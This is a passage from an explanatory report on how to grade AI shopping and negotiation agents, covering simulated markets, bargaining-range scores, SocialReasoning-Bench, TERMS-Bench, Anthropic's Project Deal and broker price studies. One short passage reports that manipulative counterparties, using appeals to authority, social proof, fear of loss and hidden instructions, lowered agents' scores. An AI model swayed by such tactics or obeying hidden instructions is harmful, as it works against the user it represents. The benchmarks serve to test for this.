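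A more direct method is to run the market again and let everyone respond. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) did this for buyers in a simulated car-rental market. Half of the 200 renters received an AI assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on before it was charged. The researchers compared copies of each market with and without assistants, using the same random events. The six sellers could change their terms in one pair of copies but not in another.

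When sellers' terms were fixed, assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day. When sellers adapted by cutting fees but raising the daily rate, the saving fell to $8.70. About $5.00 of this came from lower bills. The other $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid $120 for taxis, and the sellers' new prices barely affected this part.

A single user of a new assistant is unlikely to change what sellers charge, so $13.70 is the better estimate for that person. If half the market uses such an assistant, $8.70 is the better estimate.

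### Buyers who would have done better by staying out

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) found AI buyers that did worse than the outside option, which is usually the easiest baseline to beat. Their simulated market was for expert services, such as medical treatment, where only the seller knows what the customer needs. Four buyers and four sellers, all played by GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds.

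In each round, a buyer has a big or a small problem with equal probability. Solving it is worth $10 to the buyer. The expensive treatment solves either problem, while the cheap one solves only the small problem. The buyer can't tell which treatment it received. It can also stay out of the market and receive $1.60.

Sellers with instructions to maximise their own payoff almost always chose the cheap treatment and charged the higher of their two prices. In the version where buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, the average price paid was about $4.11. A buyer who expected the cheap treatment should therefore have expected to earn:

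0.5 × $10 − $4.11 = $0.89

Since staying out pays $1.60, the buyer should enter only if the price is $3.40 or less. But the AI buyers judged offers mainly by whether the price seemed low and paid little attention to the sellers' incentives. The four buyers earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds. If they had all stayed out every round, they would have earned 4 × 16 × $1.60 = $102.40.

People have made the same mistake. In an earlier laboratory experiment with almost identical rules, human buyers earned an average of $0.94 per round, also well below $1.60. The AI buyers earned $0.87. Both groups would have earned more by taking the outside option, but the AI buyers did only slightly worse than the human buyers.

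The sellers' instructions had a much larger effect. When Erlei and Meub told the sellers to maximise the total payoff of both sides, the buyers, still played by GPT-5.1, earned about $405. A grader comparing two buying agents should therefore have them face the same sellers.

Letting buyers recognise sellers also had inconsistent effects. With self-interested sellers, buyers earned $160 without recognition, nearly three times what they earned with it. With sellers that had no stated goal, recognition raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. Running only one version of the market would have given a misleading picture of whether reputation protects buyers.

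### What invented prices cannot show

A simulator's best answer is correct for the market its designers built, but that market may leave out things that matter in a real one. In Magentic Marketplace, a low price is never a warning sign, so the grader rewards an agent for buying the cheapest meal that meets the request. In a real market, an unusually low price may point to a small portion, old stock or a fake listing. An agent that avoided unusually low prices for these reasons would lose points in the simulator. The simulated businesses also don't learn from earlier sales, so the study can't show how businesses would adapt to agents that accept the first offer.

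The choice of market can also change which agent looks best. Ahmed and colleagues ran three models in two smaller versions of Bazaar, with three runs per model. In one, which had higher feature costs and customers who made it harder for the agent to compete, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned $297, GPT-5.4 $234 and Opus 4.6 $202. In the other, where the agent had a large advantage over its rivals, Gemini earned $4,160, Opus $3,916 and GPT-5.4 $1,320. Opus, which had led the main test, came last in the harder version and second in the easier one. Ahmed and colleagues advise treating the dollar gaps as relative signals, not as forecasts of what a deployed agent would earn.

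Simulated customers may also be too patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares them with real people in 2,790 sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for the real ones. A merchant's agent that annoys people could score well in such a simulation because customers who would leave in real life keep talking to it.

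Simulated sellers can be unrealistic too. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns that a market can produce precise-looking prices even when its sellers don't behave as the designers intended.

Before running their language-model market, Huang and Xiao measured how the simulated renters and assistants behaved and put those measurements into a simpler market with fixed rules. The simpler market predicted that renters without assistants would pay $3.60 more per day as sellers raised their rates. In the language-model market, they paid only $0.40 more, with a 95% interval from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. The forecast failed in another simulation built from the same measurements, so neither figure is a reliable guide to what real renters would pay.

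## Scoring a negotiated price

A grader can look up what the user could have paid when prices are fixed, but not when the seller haggles. The best price available to the user then depends on what the seller would have accepted, which the seller has good reason to keep secret.

Suppose a user will pay up to $100 for a used bicycle, and the seller will accept as little as $60. The bargaining range runs from $60 to $100. The agent settles at $90, so the user gains $10 of a possible $40, or 0.25 of the range.

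However, no buyer may have been able to get the $60 price. The seller doesn't know the user's limit and may hope for a better offer tomorrow. If this seller would never have gone below $80, the user could have gained at most $20, and the agent got half of that.

| Ceiling | Lowest price | Most the user could gain | Share captured at $90 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's reservation price | $60 | $40 | 0.25 | $30 |
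| The lowest price this seller would have agreed to | $80 | $20 | 0.50 | $10 |

With the $60 ceiling, the score measures how the two sides divided the gain from the sale, while with the $80 ceiling it measures how well the agent bargained with this seller. The $80 figure is much harder to find, because the grader has to know how the seller would have answered messages that the agent never sent. It may also depend on the conversation, since the same seller might come down to $80 for a patient buyer but stop at $85 after an insulting first offer.

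Another weakness of the range score is that it can change even when the negotiation doesn't. If the seller's reservation price were $75 and the seller still refused to go below $80, every message could be the same, but the agent's share would rise from 0.25 to 0.40.

Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench (May 2026) measures deals against the full bargaining range. TERMS-Bench (May 2026), developed mostly at Stanford, also calculates what an oracle would have achieved against the same counterparty.

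### The full range in SocialReasoning-Bench

In the marketplace half of SocialReasoning-Bench, an agent buys one product for its user. The buyer and the seller each have a private reservation price, and the seller's is always lower, so a deal is always possible. A language model generates these prices. According to Microsoft's *Generating data*, the model writes the product catalogue and the buyer and seller profiles, by default for 280 tasks involving 24 products.

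In the calendar half, the agent answers a meeting request from another person's agent. It knows how much its user likes each time slot, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other agent's preferences are the reverse, so the user's favourite slot is the other person's least favourite. The bargaining range is the set of slots free in both calendars, and every task has at least three such slots with different values.

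Microsoft calls its score Outcome Optimality. For a purchase within the range, it is:

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

This is the 0.25 from the bicycle example. For a meeting, the user's best mutually free slot scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If the free slots are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the user, booking the middle one scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.57.

A score of zero means different things in price negotiation and meeting scheduling. A buyer who scores zero has paid their reservation price and is no better off than without the product. A user whose meeting scores zero has the worst available slot, but may still be glad to have the meeting.

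Gemini 3 Flash, set to medium reasoning effort, played every counterparty, so differences in scores reflect the agents and not their opponents. It always opened with a proposal the agent could not properly accept, either an asking price above the buyer's limit or a meeting time that clashed with the user's calendar. Each negotiation lasted at most ten rounds.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, with two prompts. The basic prompt described only the agent's role and tools. The defensive prompt also told the agent to consult every available source and push for the best outcome for its user. Microsoft's *Running benchmarks* lists separate instructions for checking information, persisting on the user's behalf and maximising the outcome, so researchers can test the effect of each.

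Scores on newly generated tasks may not be comparable with Microsoft's unless the settings match. The generator's defaults allow six rounds of bargaining instead of ten, and as few as two shared free slots. With only two slots, a completed booking can score only 0 or 1.

### Deals at the seller's price

The agents completed nearly every task, but their Outcome Optimality in the marketplace was at or near zero, meaning the sellers kept almost the whole gain. In the bicycle example, that would be like paying $98 or $99 to a seller who would have taken $60.

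The defensive prompt raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in the calendar tasks and 0.12 in the marketplace. GPT-4.1 barely improved in either, and the other two models fell in between. On a $40 range, 0.12 is worth $4.80. Since scores can't go below zero, GPT-5.4 must have averaged at least 0.12 in the marketplace with the defensive prompt, so "near zero" slightly understates that result.

Weak models can't be the whole explanation, because one of the buyers was Gemini 3 Flash, the same model as the seller. That buyer had a higher reasoning setting than the seller but still gave up nearly everything. In the marketplace, the two sides' shares add up to 1, so two equally skilled negotiators in equally strong positions should average about 0.5 each. Something about the buyer's position or instructions must have put it at a disadvantage. The seller's high opening price is an obvious possible cause,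 but Microsoft didn't vary it.

Agents did better in the calendar tasks, though Microsoft says they still averaged less than half of the available value. That is hard to reconcile with another Microsoft result, in which Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.5 on both Outcome Optimality and Due Diligence (a separate score for the agent's conduct) in 90% of calendar tasks. Its average Outcome Optimality must have been at least 0.45. The two results are consistent only if most of those bookings scored barely above 0.5, or if the results came from different prompts.

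Microsoft also tested agents against counterparties that tried to manipulate them. It lists appeals to authority, social proof, fear of loss and hidden instructions among the tactics that worked. These counterparties substantially lowered the calendar scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Marketplace scores hardly changed, but they were already close to the minimum.

For calendars, a higher score isn't always better for the user. The person asking for a meeting may be the user's boss, a client or a stranger, and Outcome Optimality is calculated the same way for all of them. An agent that insists on its user's favourite slot scores 1 even if the user would gladly have accepted another time for the boss. Microsoft acknowledges this and hopes to develop measures that take relationships into account. A grader could also include the relationship in the value function by giving extra value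 to slots that suit the boss.

### A counterparty with known rules

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the opposing language model with a script. GPT-5.2 puts the script's decisions into words but can't change them. The script therefore gives the grader the probability of every response, including responses to offers the agent never made.

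At the start of each negotiation, TERMS-Bench draws a hidden type for the counterparty, made up of its reservation price, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The agent sees only prices and messages. It may play the buyer or the seller and has its own reservation price.

The counterparty never accepts a price beyond its limit. Within that limit, it is more likely to accept as urgency rises, the deadline approaches and the price gets better for it. If the agent has recently held firm, a conciliatory counterparty becomes more willing to accept and an aggressive one less willing.

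If the counterparty declines, it usually makes a new offer closer to its own limit:

new offer = last offer − λ × (last offer − limit) + random noise

λ is the share of the remaining distance that the counterparty concedes. At the default settings, before any adjustment for the agent's concessions, it is 0.26 for a neutral counterparty of medium urgency, 0.36 for a conciliatory one and 0.16 for an aggressive one. Large recent concessions by the agent reduce λ, so the counterparty concedes more slowly. The counterparty can walk away only in the second half of the negotiation, and only if the agent's latest offer is beyond the counterparty's limit.

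Suppose a neutral bicycle seller with a $60 limit opens at $120. Without noise, and if the buyer concedes nothing, the seller's offers are:

| Seller's offer | Price | Share of the range for a buyer with a $100 limit |
|---|---|---|
| First | $120.00 | Over the limit |
| Second | $104.40 | Over the limit |
| Third | $92.86 | 0.18 |
| Fourth | $84.31 | 0.39 |
| Fifth | $77.99 | 0.55 |
| Sixth | $73.31 | 0.67 |

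A buyer does well against this seller by being patient and making low offers. If the permitted prices run from $0 to $200 and we ignore the effect of earlier offers, the seller has a 48% chance of accepting $60 in the fifth of ten rounds, even though that price leaves the seller with no gain. The chance of accepting $90 in the same round is 69%.

### Calculating the best way to bargain

The oracle in TERMS-Bench is given the script and the odds of each hidden type, but not which type it is facing. It also gets the counterparty's tone and bargaining posture as labels, while the agent has to infer them from messages. Its plan is therefore close to the best decision possible with what was known at the time, as in Pandora's search problem, except that the oracle has some information the agent lacks.

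Zhang and colleagues calculate the plan by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last round. For example, suppose that in a simplified bicycle sale the buyer's limit is still $100, and the seller's limit is $60 with probability 0.4 and $80 with probability 0.6. In the last round, the seller accepts any price at or above the seller's limit.

An offer of $60 in the last round gains $40 with probability 0.4, for an average gain of $16. An offer of $80 always succeeds and gains $20, so the buyer should offer $80. Reaching the last round with these beliefs is therefore worth $20.

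The buyer can now work out what to do one round earlier. If the seller asks for $85, and sellers with either limit are equally likely to do so, the buyer should wait, because accepting gains $15 and waiting is worth $20. If the seller asks for $75, the limit can't be $80, so it must be $60. The buyer should turn down the immediate $25 gain, because offering $60 in the last round will gain $40.

The full calculation does the same for about 300 combinations of limit, urgency and stance. At each point, it updates the odds of each type and compares the values of accepting, leaving and offering each possible price. The value of an offer p is:

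Σ b(t) × [a × u(p) + (1 − a)(1 − w) × V]

Here b(t) is the current probability that the other party is of type t, a is the chance that a party of this type accepts p, and w is the chance that they walk away if they don't accept. The user's gain at price p is u(p), and V is the expected value of continuing from the next round. Walking away adds nothing to the sum because the user then gains zero.

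Even the best plan doesn't always capture the full range. In the simplified sale, a buyer who offers $80 in the last round to a seller with a $60 limit gets only half the range, even though the decision was correct. The oracle is the best only against this script, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it would be the best negotiator against people.

### How 13 models compared with the oracle

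Each agent faced the same 1,800 negotiations, 300 with each of six groups of counterparties. The groups differed in how strongly they reacted to the agent's offers and how much their tone revealed. In each group, a deal was possible in 200 negotiations, and in 100 of those the counterparty was in more of a hurry. In the other 100, no deal could suit both sides. The agents played buyer and seller equally often and made the first offer half the time.

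The main score, surplus efficiency, divides the agent's gain by the full range, as Outcome Optimality does, and counts a missed deal as zero. The percentage of oracle compares the agent's result with the oracle's.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Surplus efficiency | Percentage of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 66.6% |
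| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.531 | 59.4% |
| Rule: concede 30% each time | 99.9% | 0.387 | 42.7% |
| Rule: concede 10% each time | 94.5% | 0.290 | 33.3% |
| Rule: concede 1% each time | 92.2% | 0.273 | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 22.2% |

Dividing surplus efficiency by the percentage of oracle suggests that the oracle captured about 90% of the range. Using the oracle's result as the ceiling, instead of the full range, therefore raises each score only modestly. It also reverses the order of the top two models, but their margins of error overlap on both measures.

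The three simple rules move a fixed percentage of the way towards the agent's own limit with every offer. All three beat GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, but lost to the other 12 models. Surprisingly, the rule that conceded fastest did best. It closed more deals and got a larger share in each one, 0.387 against 0.296 for the rule that conceded slowest. The slowest rule's offers barely moved, so it must have started too close to its limit or accepted the other side's offers too readily.

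Every model also captured less of the range from counterparties whose friendly or threatening tone revealed their stance than from neutral ones, although the tone should have been useful information. The loss was smallest for GPT-5.4 (0.009 of the range) and largest for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 (0.063), and it was statistically clear for nine of the 13 models. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the agents to concede too much, while pressure made their bargaining erratic.

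The agents' record on impossible deals was nearly perfect, but final deals don't show every mistake. GLM-5.1 broke a serious rule in 1.33% of all its negotiations, for example by offering a price beyond its own limit. If no deal is possible, such an offer is usually still not good enough for the other side, so the user isn't harmed. But a real counterparty with a different limit might have accepted it.

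To express the scores in money, Zhang and colleagues added costs and resale values to 192 negotiations in which the agent played a merchant. Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best simple rule. Opus missed 29% of the available profit, the rule missed 50%, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%.

Another version takes its prices from the Amazon price histories of 831 products. The bargaining range is about a tenth as wide relative to the permitted prices, so the product's usual price matters more as a guide. The 11 models tested in both versions ranked similarly (rank correlation 0.90), with Opus 4.6 still first. Stronger models tended to improve and weaker ones to get worse. None of the 11 agreed to an impossible deal.

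This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the invented prices, but weaker evidence about real sellers, because the counterparty follows the same script in both versions. Amazon's price histories also record only the prices shoppers could have paid, so they don't show how anyone haggled.

### Why GPT-5.4 scored near zero on one test and 0.53 on the other

GPT-5.4 gave sellers almost the whole range in SocialReasoning-Bench, but kept just over half of it in TERMS-Bench. The measure can't explain the difference, because both scores use the full range as the denominator and GPT-5.4 closed nearly every possible deal in both tests.

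| | SocialReasoning-Bench marketplace | TERMS-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | Gemini 3 Flash | Script that moves towards its limit |
| Agent's role | Buyer | Buyer or seller |
| First offer | Always from the counterparty | From each side half the time |
| Counterparty's opening price | Always unacceptable to the agent | Sometimes acceptable |
| What the agent has to produce | Messages and offers | Messages, offers and an estimate of the counterparty's hidden type |
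| GPT-5.4's share of the range | Near zero | 0.531 |

The counterparties seem the most likely explanation. The scripted seller keeps lowering its price even if the buyer does nothing, and in the bicycle example a buyer who waits for the fifth offer gets 0.55 of the range. Gemini 3 Flash can repeat its price until the last round. If it did, the buyer had to choose between a poor deal and no deal, and most of these agents accepted the poor deal.

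Opening prices may also matter. TERMS-Bench sets the counterparty's first price at that party's own limit plus a random share of the distance to the highest permitted price. If prices can go up to $200, the neutral bicycle seller opens between about $84 and $155, and a little under a quarter of those openings are below the buyer's $100 limit. An agent that accepts one of them gets a fair share without bargaining. In SocialReasoning-Bench, the seller always opens above the buyer's limit, so an agent that haggles only until the price becomes acceptable will pay almost its full limit.

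Zhang and colleagues found that neither the agent's role nor who made the opening offer explained the weaknesses they observed. This is some evidence against the opening offer as an explanation, but unlike Microsoft, they didn't require every opening offer to be unacceptable.

The instructions differ as well. TERMS-Bench makes the agent estimate the counterparty's limit, urgency and stance in every round, which may remind it that the other side can concede more. In Microsoft's test, guidance alone improved GPT-5.4's result by 0.12, so wording could explain part of the gap but probably not most of it.

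An agent can also bargain competently and still get a low range score. Suppose Gemini, playing the bicycle seller, would never have gone below $95 despite its $60 limit. An agent that paid $96 would score 0.10 on the full range, but 4/5 = 0.80 on the range the seller would actually accept. The evidence partly rules this out, because GPT-5.4 got lower prices from the same seller after receiving better instructions. The original prices therefore weren't the best available, but nobody knows how much lower the seller would have gone.

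Neither test can show how much each difference contributed, because the differences were all introduced at once. A researcher could find out by giving GPT-5.4 the same limits, openings and instructions against both counterparties, then changing one at a time. Running many bargaining strategies against the Gemini seller would also help, because the lowest price any of them obtained would show that a buyer could get the price at least that low.

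Until someone does this, neither 0.53 nor zero should be taken as GPT-5.4's general negotiating ability, because people who use agents will meet some sellers who concede steadily and others who barely move.

### Good deals that fail even when both sides bargain well

The models in TERMS-Bench closed nearly every possible deal, but when both sides bargain strategically, a deal can fail without the agent having made a mistake, even if the limits overlap. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that some worthwhile deals generally have to fail if each side's limit is private.

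The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem covers one buyer and one seller whose price limits are independent. Each knows only how likely each possible limit is for the other, and either might value the item more. Both are free to refuse, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

A seller with a $60 limit can often get more by acting as if the limit were $80. This only shifts money from buyer to seller if the buyer would have paid $100, but it prevents a deal if the buyer would have paid $70. A procedure could remove the temptation by rewarding both sides for being honest, but the rewards would add up to more than the trades are worth. Sending both limits to a neutral computer program doesn't help, because each side would have the same reason to misreport its limit.

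Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) calculates the total gains in this case on a scale from 0 to 1. The table converts them to dollars and adds how often a worthwhile deal goes ahead.

| Procedure | Worthwhile deals that go ahead | Average gain per pair | Share of the ideal |
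|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal happens | 100% | $16.67 | 100% |
| Best procedure possible with private limits | 56% | $14.06 | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50, take it or leave it | 50% | $12.50 | 75% |

The best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. It loses nearly half of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the value, because the lost deals are the ones worth the least. To make every worthwhile deal happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least $16.67 per pair, which is as much as the deals are worth per pair.

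One way to reach the 84% is a game in which both sides name a price simultaneously. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, the buyer names two-thirds of their own limit plus $8.33. The seller names two-thirds of their own limit plus $25 if that limit is low enough to make a sale possible.

In the bicycle example, the buyer would name $75 and the seller $65, and they would trade at $70. If the seller's limit were $80, the buyer would still name $75 and there would be no deal, although a price of $90 would have left each of them $10 better off. Neither would have made a mistake. A buyer who named a higher price would make some of these lost deals but pay more in the deals that would have happened anyway.

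The theorem doesn't determine how buyer and seller should split the gain, so it can't justify a marketplace score near zero. It also doesn't apply directly to either benchmark. Microsoft always sets the seller's limit below the buyer's, so the limits aren't independent. The counterparties in TERMS-Bench follow a script instead of choosing the strategy that earns them most. Deal rates near 100% are therefore possible in these tests, but they may not carry over to markets where capable agents bargain for both sides.

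The result also has exceptions. If the seller's limit is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 allows every worthwhile deal. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that full efficiency is also possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. Even when some loss is unavoidable, Kang and Vondrák prove that if both limits come from the same distribution, a fixed price equal to that distribution's average secures at least half of the ideal gains.

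A grader can use this to decide which failed deals to examine. In the $0 to $100 market, an agent that loses a deal worth $10 to the two sides combined may still have used the best available strategy. But if the buyer would have paid $95 and the seller would have taken $25, both sides' best strategies lead to a sale, so at least one of them bargained badly.

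## Comparisons that work when the best option is unknown

With a catalogue, a simulator or a scripted seller, the grader can look up or calculate the best outcome. This is rarely possible for real purchases. Nobody has a complete list of the washing machines on sale at a given time, and sellers don't publish their reservation prices. The grader can still compare the agent's result with another agent's result, a person's choice or a published price. Some simulated tests also use this kind of comparison, measuring agents against fixed-concession rules in bargaining and bandit algorithms in pricing. These comparisons are easier to make in real settings, but they measure something narrower than how much the user lost.

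### Selling the same bike twice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents, with $100 each, then posted listings and bargained without consulting their users.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, the company's smallest model at the time. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000.

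The copies let the grader compare agents selling the same item. A snowboard's price alone is weak evidence of how well the agent sold it, because a good snowboard sells for more than a bad one whoever handles the sale. If the same snowboard sells for $50 through Opus in one market and $45 through Haiku in another, the $5 difference can't come from the snowboard. It could still come from chance, but averaging over many items reduces that effect.

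The $3.64 advantage for Opus sellers mentioned earlier comes from 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other. However, the buyer's model could also differ between the two sales. To separate the two effects, Anthropic fitted a formula to all 782 sales:

price = item's usual price + market effect + a × (seller has Opus) + b × (buyer has Opus) + chance

The last two variables are 1 if that side has Opus and 0 if it has Haiku. The comparison uses the 161 items that sold at least twice, because you can't see from a single sale how an item's price changes with the agents. Anthropic estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial.

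By these estimates, the same item would cost $5.13 more if an Opus agent sold it to a Haiku agent than if they swapped roles. If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents. Most of the price advantage therefore came at the expense of the person on the other side.

The raw averages would have been misleading. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model. The two groups of buyers probably bought different items.

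Even the paired comparison covers only completed sales, which are not a random sample. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising opportunities. An item that Haiku failed to sell also has no Haiku price to compare. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, but Haiku users might have made some of those deals if they hadn't been competing with Opus.

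### What a $27 difference leaves out

Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38, so Opus got the seller $27 more. But the comparison doesn't show that $65 was a good price. The buyer's agent had advertised that it could pay up to $100. If that was the buyer's true limit, Opus could have got up to $35 more.

Anthropic's interviews covered the most buyers would pay and the least sellers would accept. Anthropic could use those limits to calculate how much of the bargaining range each agent captured, although people don't always know or state their true limits.

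Prices also don't show whether the user needed the item. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A lower price would have made that agent look better without making the second snowboard much more useful.

Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets, so they could compare the outcomes themselves. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. The average fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals, on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides.

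Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are weaker evidence. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for a standard test to rule out chance. The 11 who preferred Haiku may also have been right, since getting something they really wanted could easily be worth a few extra dollars.

### Identical shares at the same moment

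Parallel runs are easier in share trading because every ordinary share in a company is the same, so researchers can place identical orders with several brokers at once and compare the prices. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, placed 85,000 simultaneous orders through six accounts at five brokers. The average cost of buying and then selling, before commission, ranged from 0.07% to 0.46%.

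The average retail trade is $8,000, according to WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022). A trade of that size would cost $5.60 in the cheapest account and $36.80 in the most expensive. A customer with only one account would have no obvious way to notice the difference.

Test orders can also show what a better rule might have saved. Retail brokers send most orders to wholesalers, firms that carry out the trades. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024) compared wholesalers using 150,000 real trades and found that some were persistently more expensive, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In a simulation, choosing wholesalers by their past performance cut trading costs by 34%.

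This baseline is fairer than picking the cheapest wholesaler in hindsight, because a broker could have known past performance at the time. But past trades can't fully show how wholesalers would react if brokers started moving their business. Existing wholesalers cut trading costs by 14% after a new competitor entered, so the true saving could be larger than the simulated one.

### How the SEC arrived at $34.1 million

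Share trading also has the public price quotes mentioned earlier. If a broker buys shares for less than the lowest public offer, the difference is called price improvement. *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, uses price improvement to estimate how much Robinhood's customers lost.

Suppose the lowest public offer for a share is $50.00. Robinhood buys 500 shares at $49.99 and a competitor buys them at $49.96.

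| | Robinhood | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Price improvement | $5 | $20 |
| Commission | $0 | $5 |
| Customer's gain against the public offer | $5 | $15 |

Robinhood's customer did well compared with the public offer but lost $10 compared with the competitor's customer. The SEC made the comparison with competitors and found that certain Robinhood orders between October 2016 and June 2019 lost about $34.1 million, even after subtracting the roughly $5 commission that competitors charged. Because the figure covers only "certain" orders, it may leave out small trades on which customers saved money. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

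The SEC measured this loss against what other brokers achieved, using the public price as a common reference for orders placed at different times. An opinion piece by the technology company TinyFish argues that the SEC could calculate the loss only because there was a public price to subtract from, but that is only partly right. Without a public price, a grader could still compare shopping agents that buy the same model of washing machine on the same day and on the same delivery terms.

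Robinhood's own baseline was too narrow because it included only trading firms that had agreed to pay Robinhood unusually high fees for its orders. From 2017, its software sent each order to whichever of these firms had given the most price improvement on that stock over the previous 30 days, a rule similar to the one Huang and colleagues tested. When one firm offered to pay less, Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

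FINRA found that Robinhood's reviews focused on the firms it already used. A shopping agent's developer could make the same mistake by comparing the agent's prices only with those of shops that pay to be included.

### Plans made by people

A holiday has no public price to compare with, but there may be a plan that a person made. For *TripTailor*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 4,000 highly rated itineraries for 40 Chinese cities from online travel agencies, then tested whether language models could produce better plans for 703 of the trips.

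Without special help, the best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, beat the existing itinerary 9.4% of the time on the benchmark's overall measure. GPT-4o mini beat it only 1.0% of the time, but this rose to 16.2% when the researchers divided the planning into separate steps. These models all date from 2024, so the results don't show how today's agents would do.

The existing itineraries also had an unfair advantage, because the requests the agent had to satisfy were based on them. Shen and colleagues gave each itinerary to a language model and asked it to write the kind of request a traveller might have made. If the itinerary included gardens, spicy food and slow mornings, the request would probably mention them.

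The references were also only partly human-made. The researchers assigned random departure cities and dates, added transport and any missing meals, and had a language model rewrite the result.

The choice of judge mattered too. Shen and colleagues used two language models to compare plans, and separately trained a model to score how well a plan suited a request. The language models preferred o1-mini's plan to the existing one 23.2% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. The trained model reversed the order, with 12.4% for o1-mini and 22.3% for GPT-4o. A grader can't tell from these results whether o1-mini or GPT-4o matched travellers' preferences better.

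If the judge is fair, an agent that beats human plans half the time is about as good as the people who made them. The best possible trip may still be much better than the agent's plans or the human ones. Comparing the agent with human plans is most useful for deciding whether to delegate, but that decision depends on the plan this user would have made, which may be worse than a highly rated itinerary.

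TinyFish suggests sampling completed purchases and asking buyers what they would have chosen instead. This would capture tastes that a price comparison misses. But someone would first have to find alternatives to show the buyers, and buyers may defend a purchase they have already made.

### The best answer found so far

If several agents attempt the same purchase, the grader can pool every suitable offer they find and use the best one as the ceiling. Suppose three agents look for the original washing machine and find it at $510, $560 and $640. An agent that paid $560 has $50 of regret. If a fourth agent later finds the machine at $480, its regret rises to $80. As long as the offers are genuine and were available at the time, the user lost at least as much as the pooled regret.

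Better agents will find cheaper offers, so old results will look worse over time. They will also look worse if the grader makes more attempts. Suppose each attempt finds a price that is equally likely to be anywhere from $480 to $640. The lowest of three prices averages $520, the lowest of seven averages $500 and the lowest of 15 averages $490.

A score calculated from three attempts isn't comparable with one calculated from 15. The grader should save every offer with its date and recalculate the old scores when a better offer turns up, but it shouldn't count offers that appeared only after the purchase.

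The overlap between agents' results gives some idea of how much the pool is missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. If one agent finds 20 suitable offers and another finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the agents found 25 different offers, so about five are probably missing. This estimate assumes that the agents search independently. If both rely on the same search engine, their results will overlap more and the pool will look more complete than it is.

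### Five attempts and a judge

In an open-ended conversation, the grader can't pick the best result by lowest price, so a judge has to choose. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge this way when it tests a method for inferring other agents' hidden goals. Some of the tests have a payoff table, so the researchers could calculate the best answer exactly. Others are role-played conversations, such as bargaining over a purchase or asking for a donation.

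For the conversations, the researchers told a reference agent about the other side's hidden character and ran it five times. A language-model judge scored the attempts, and the researchers used the best one as the reference. The reference averaged 3.540 points, compared with 2.990 to 3.110 for the five ordinary methods.

Most of this lead seems to come from picking the best attempt. When Shi and colleagues gave an agent the same hidden information but only one attempt, it scored about as well as the ordinary methods. They attribute the gap mainly to the extra attempts and to variation in the judge's scores.

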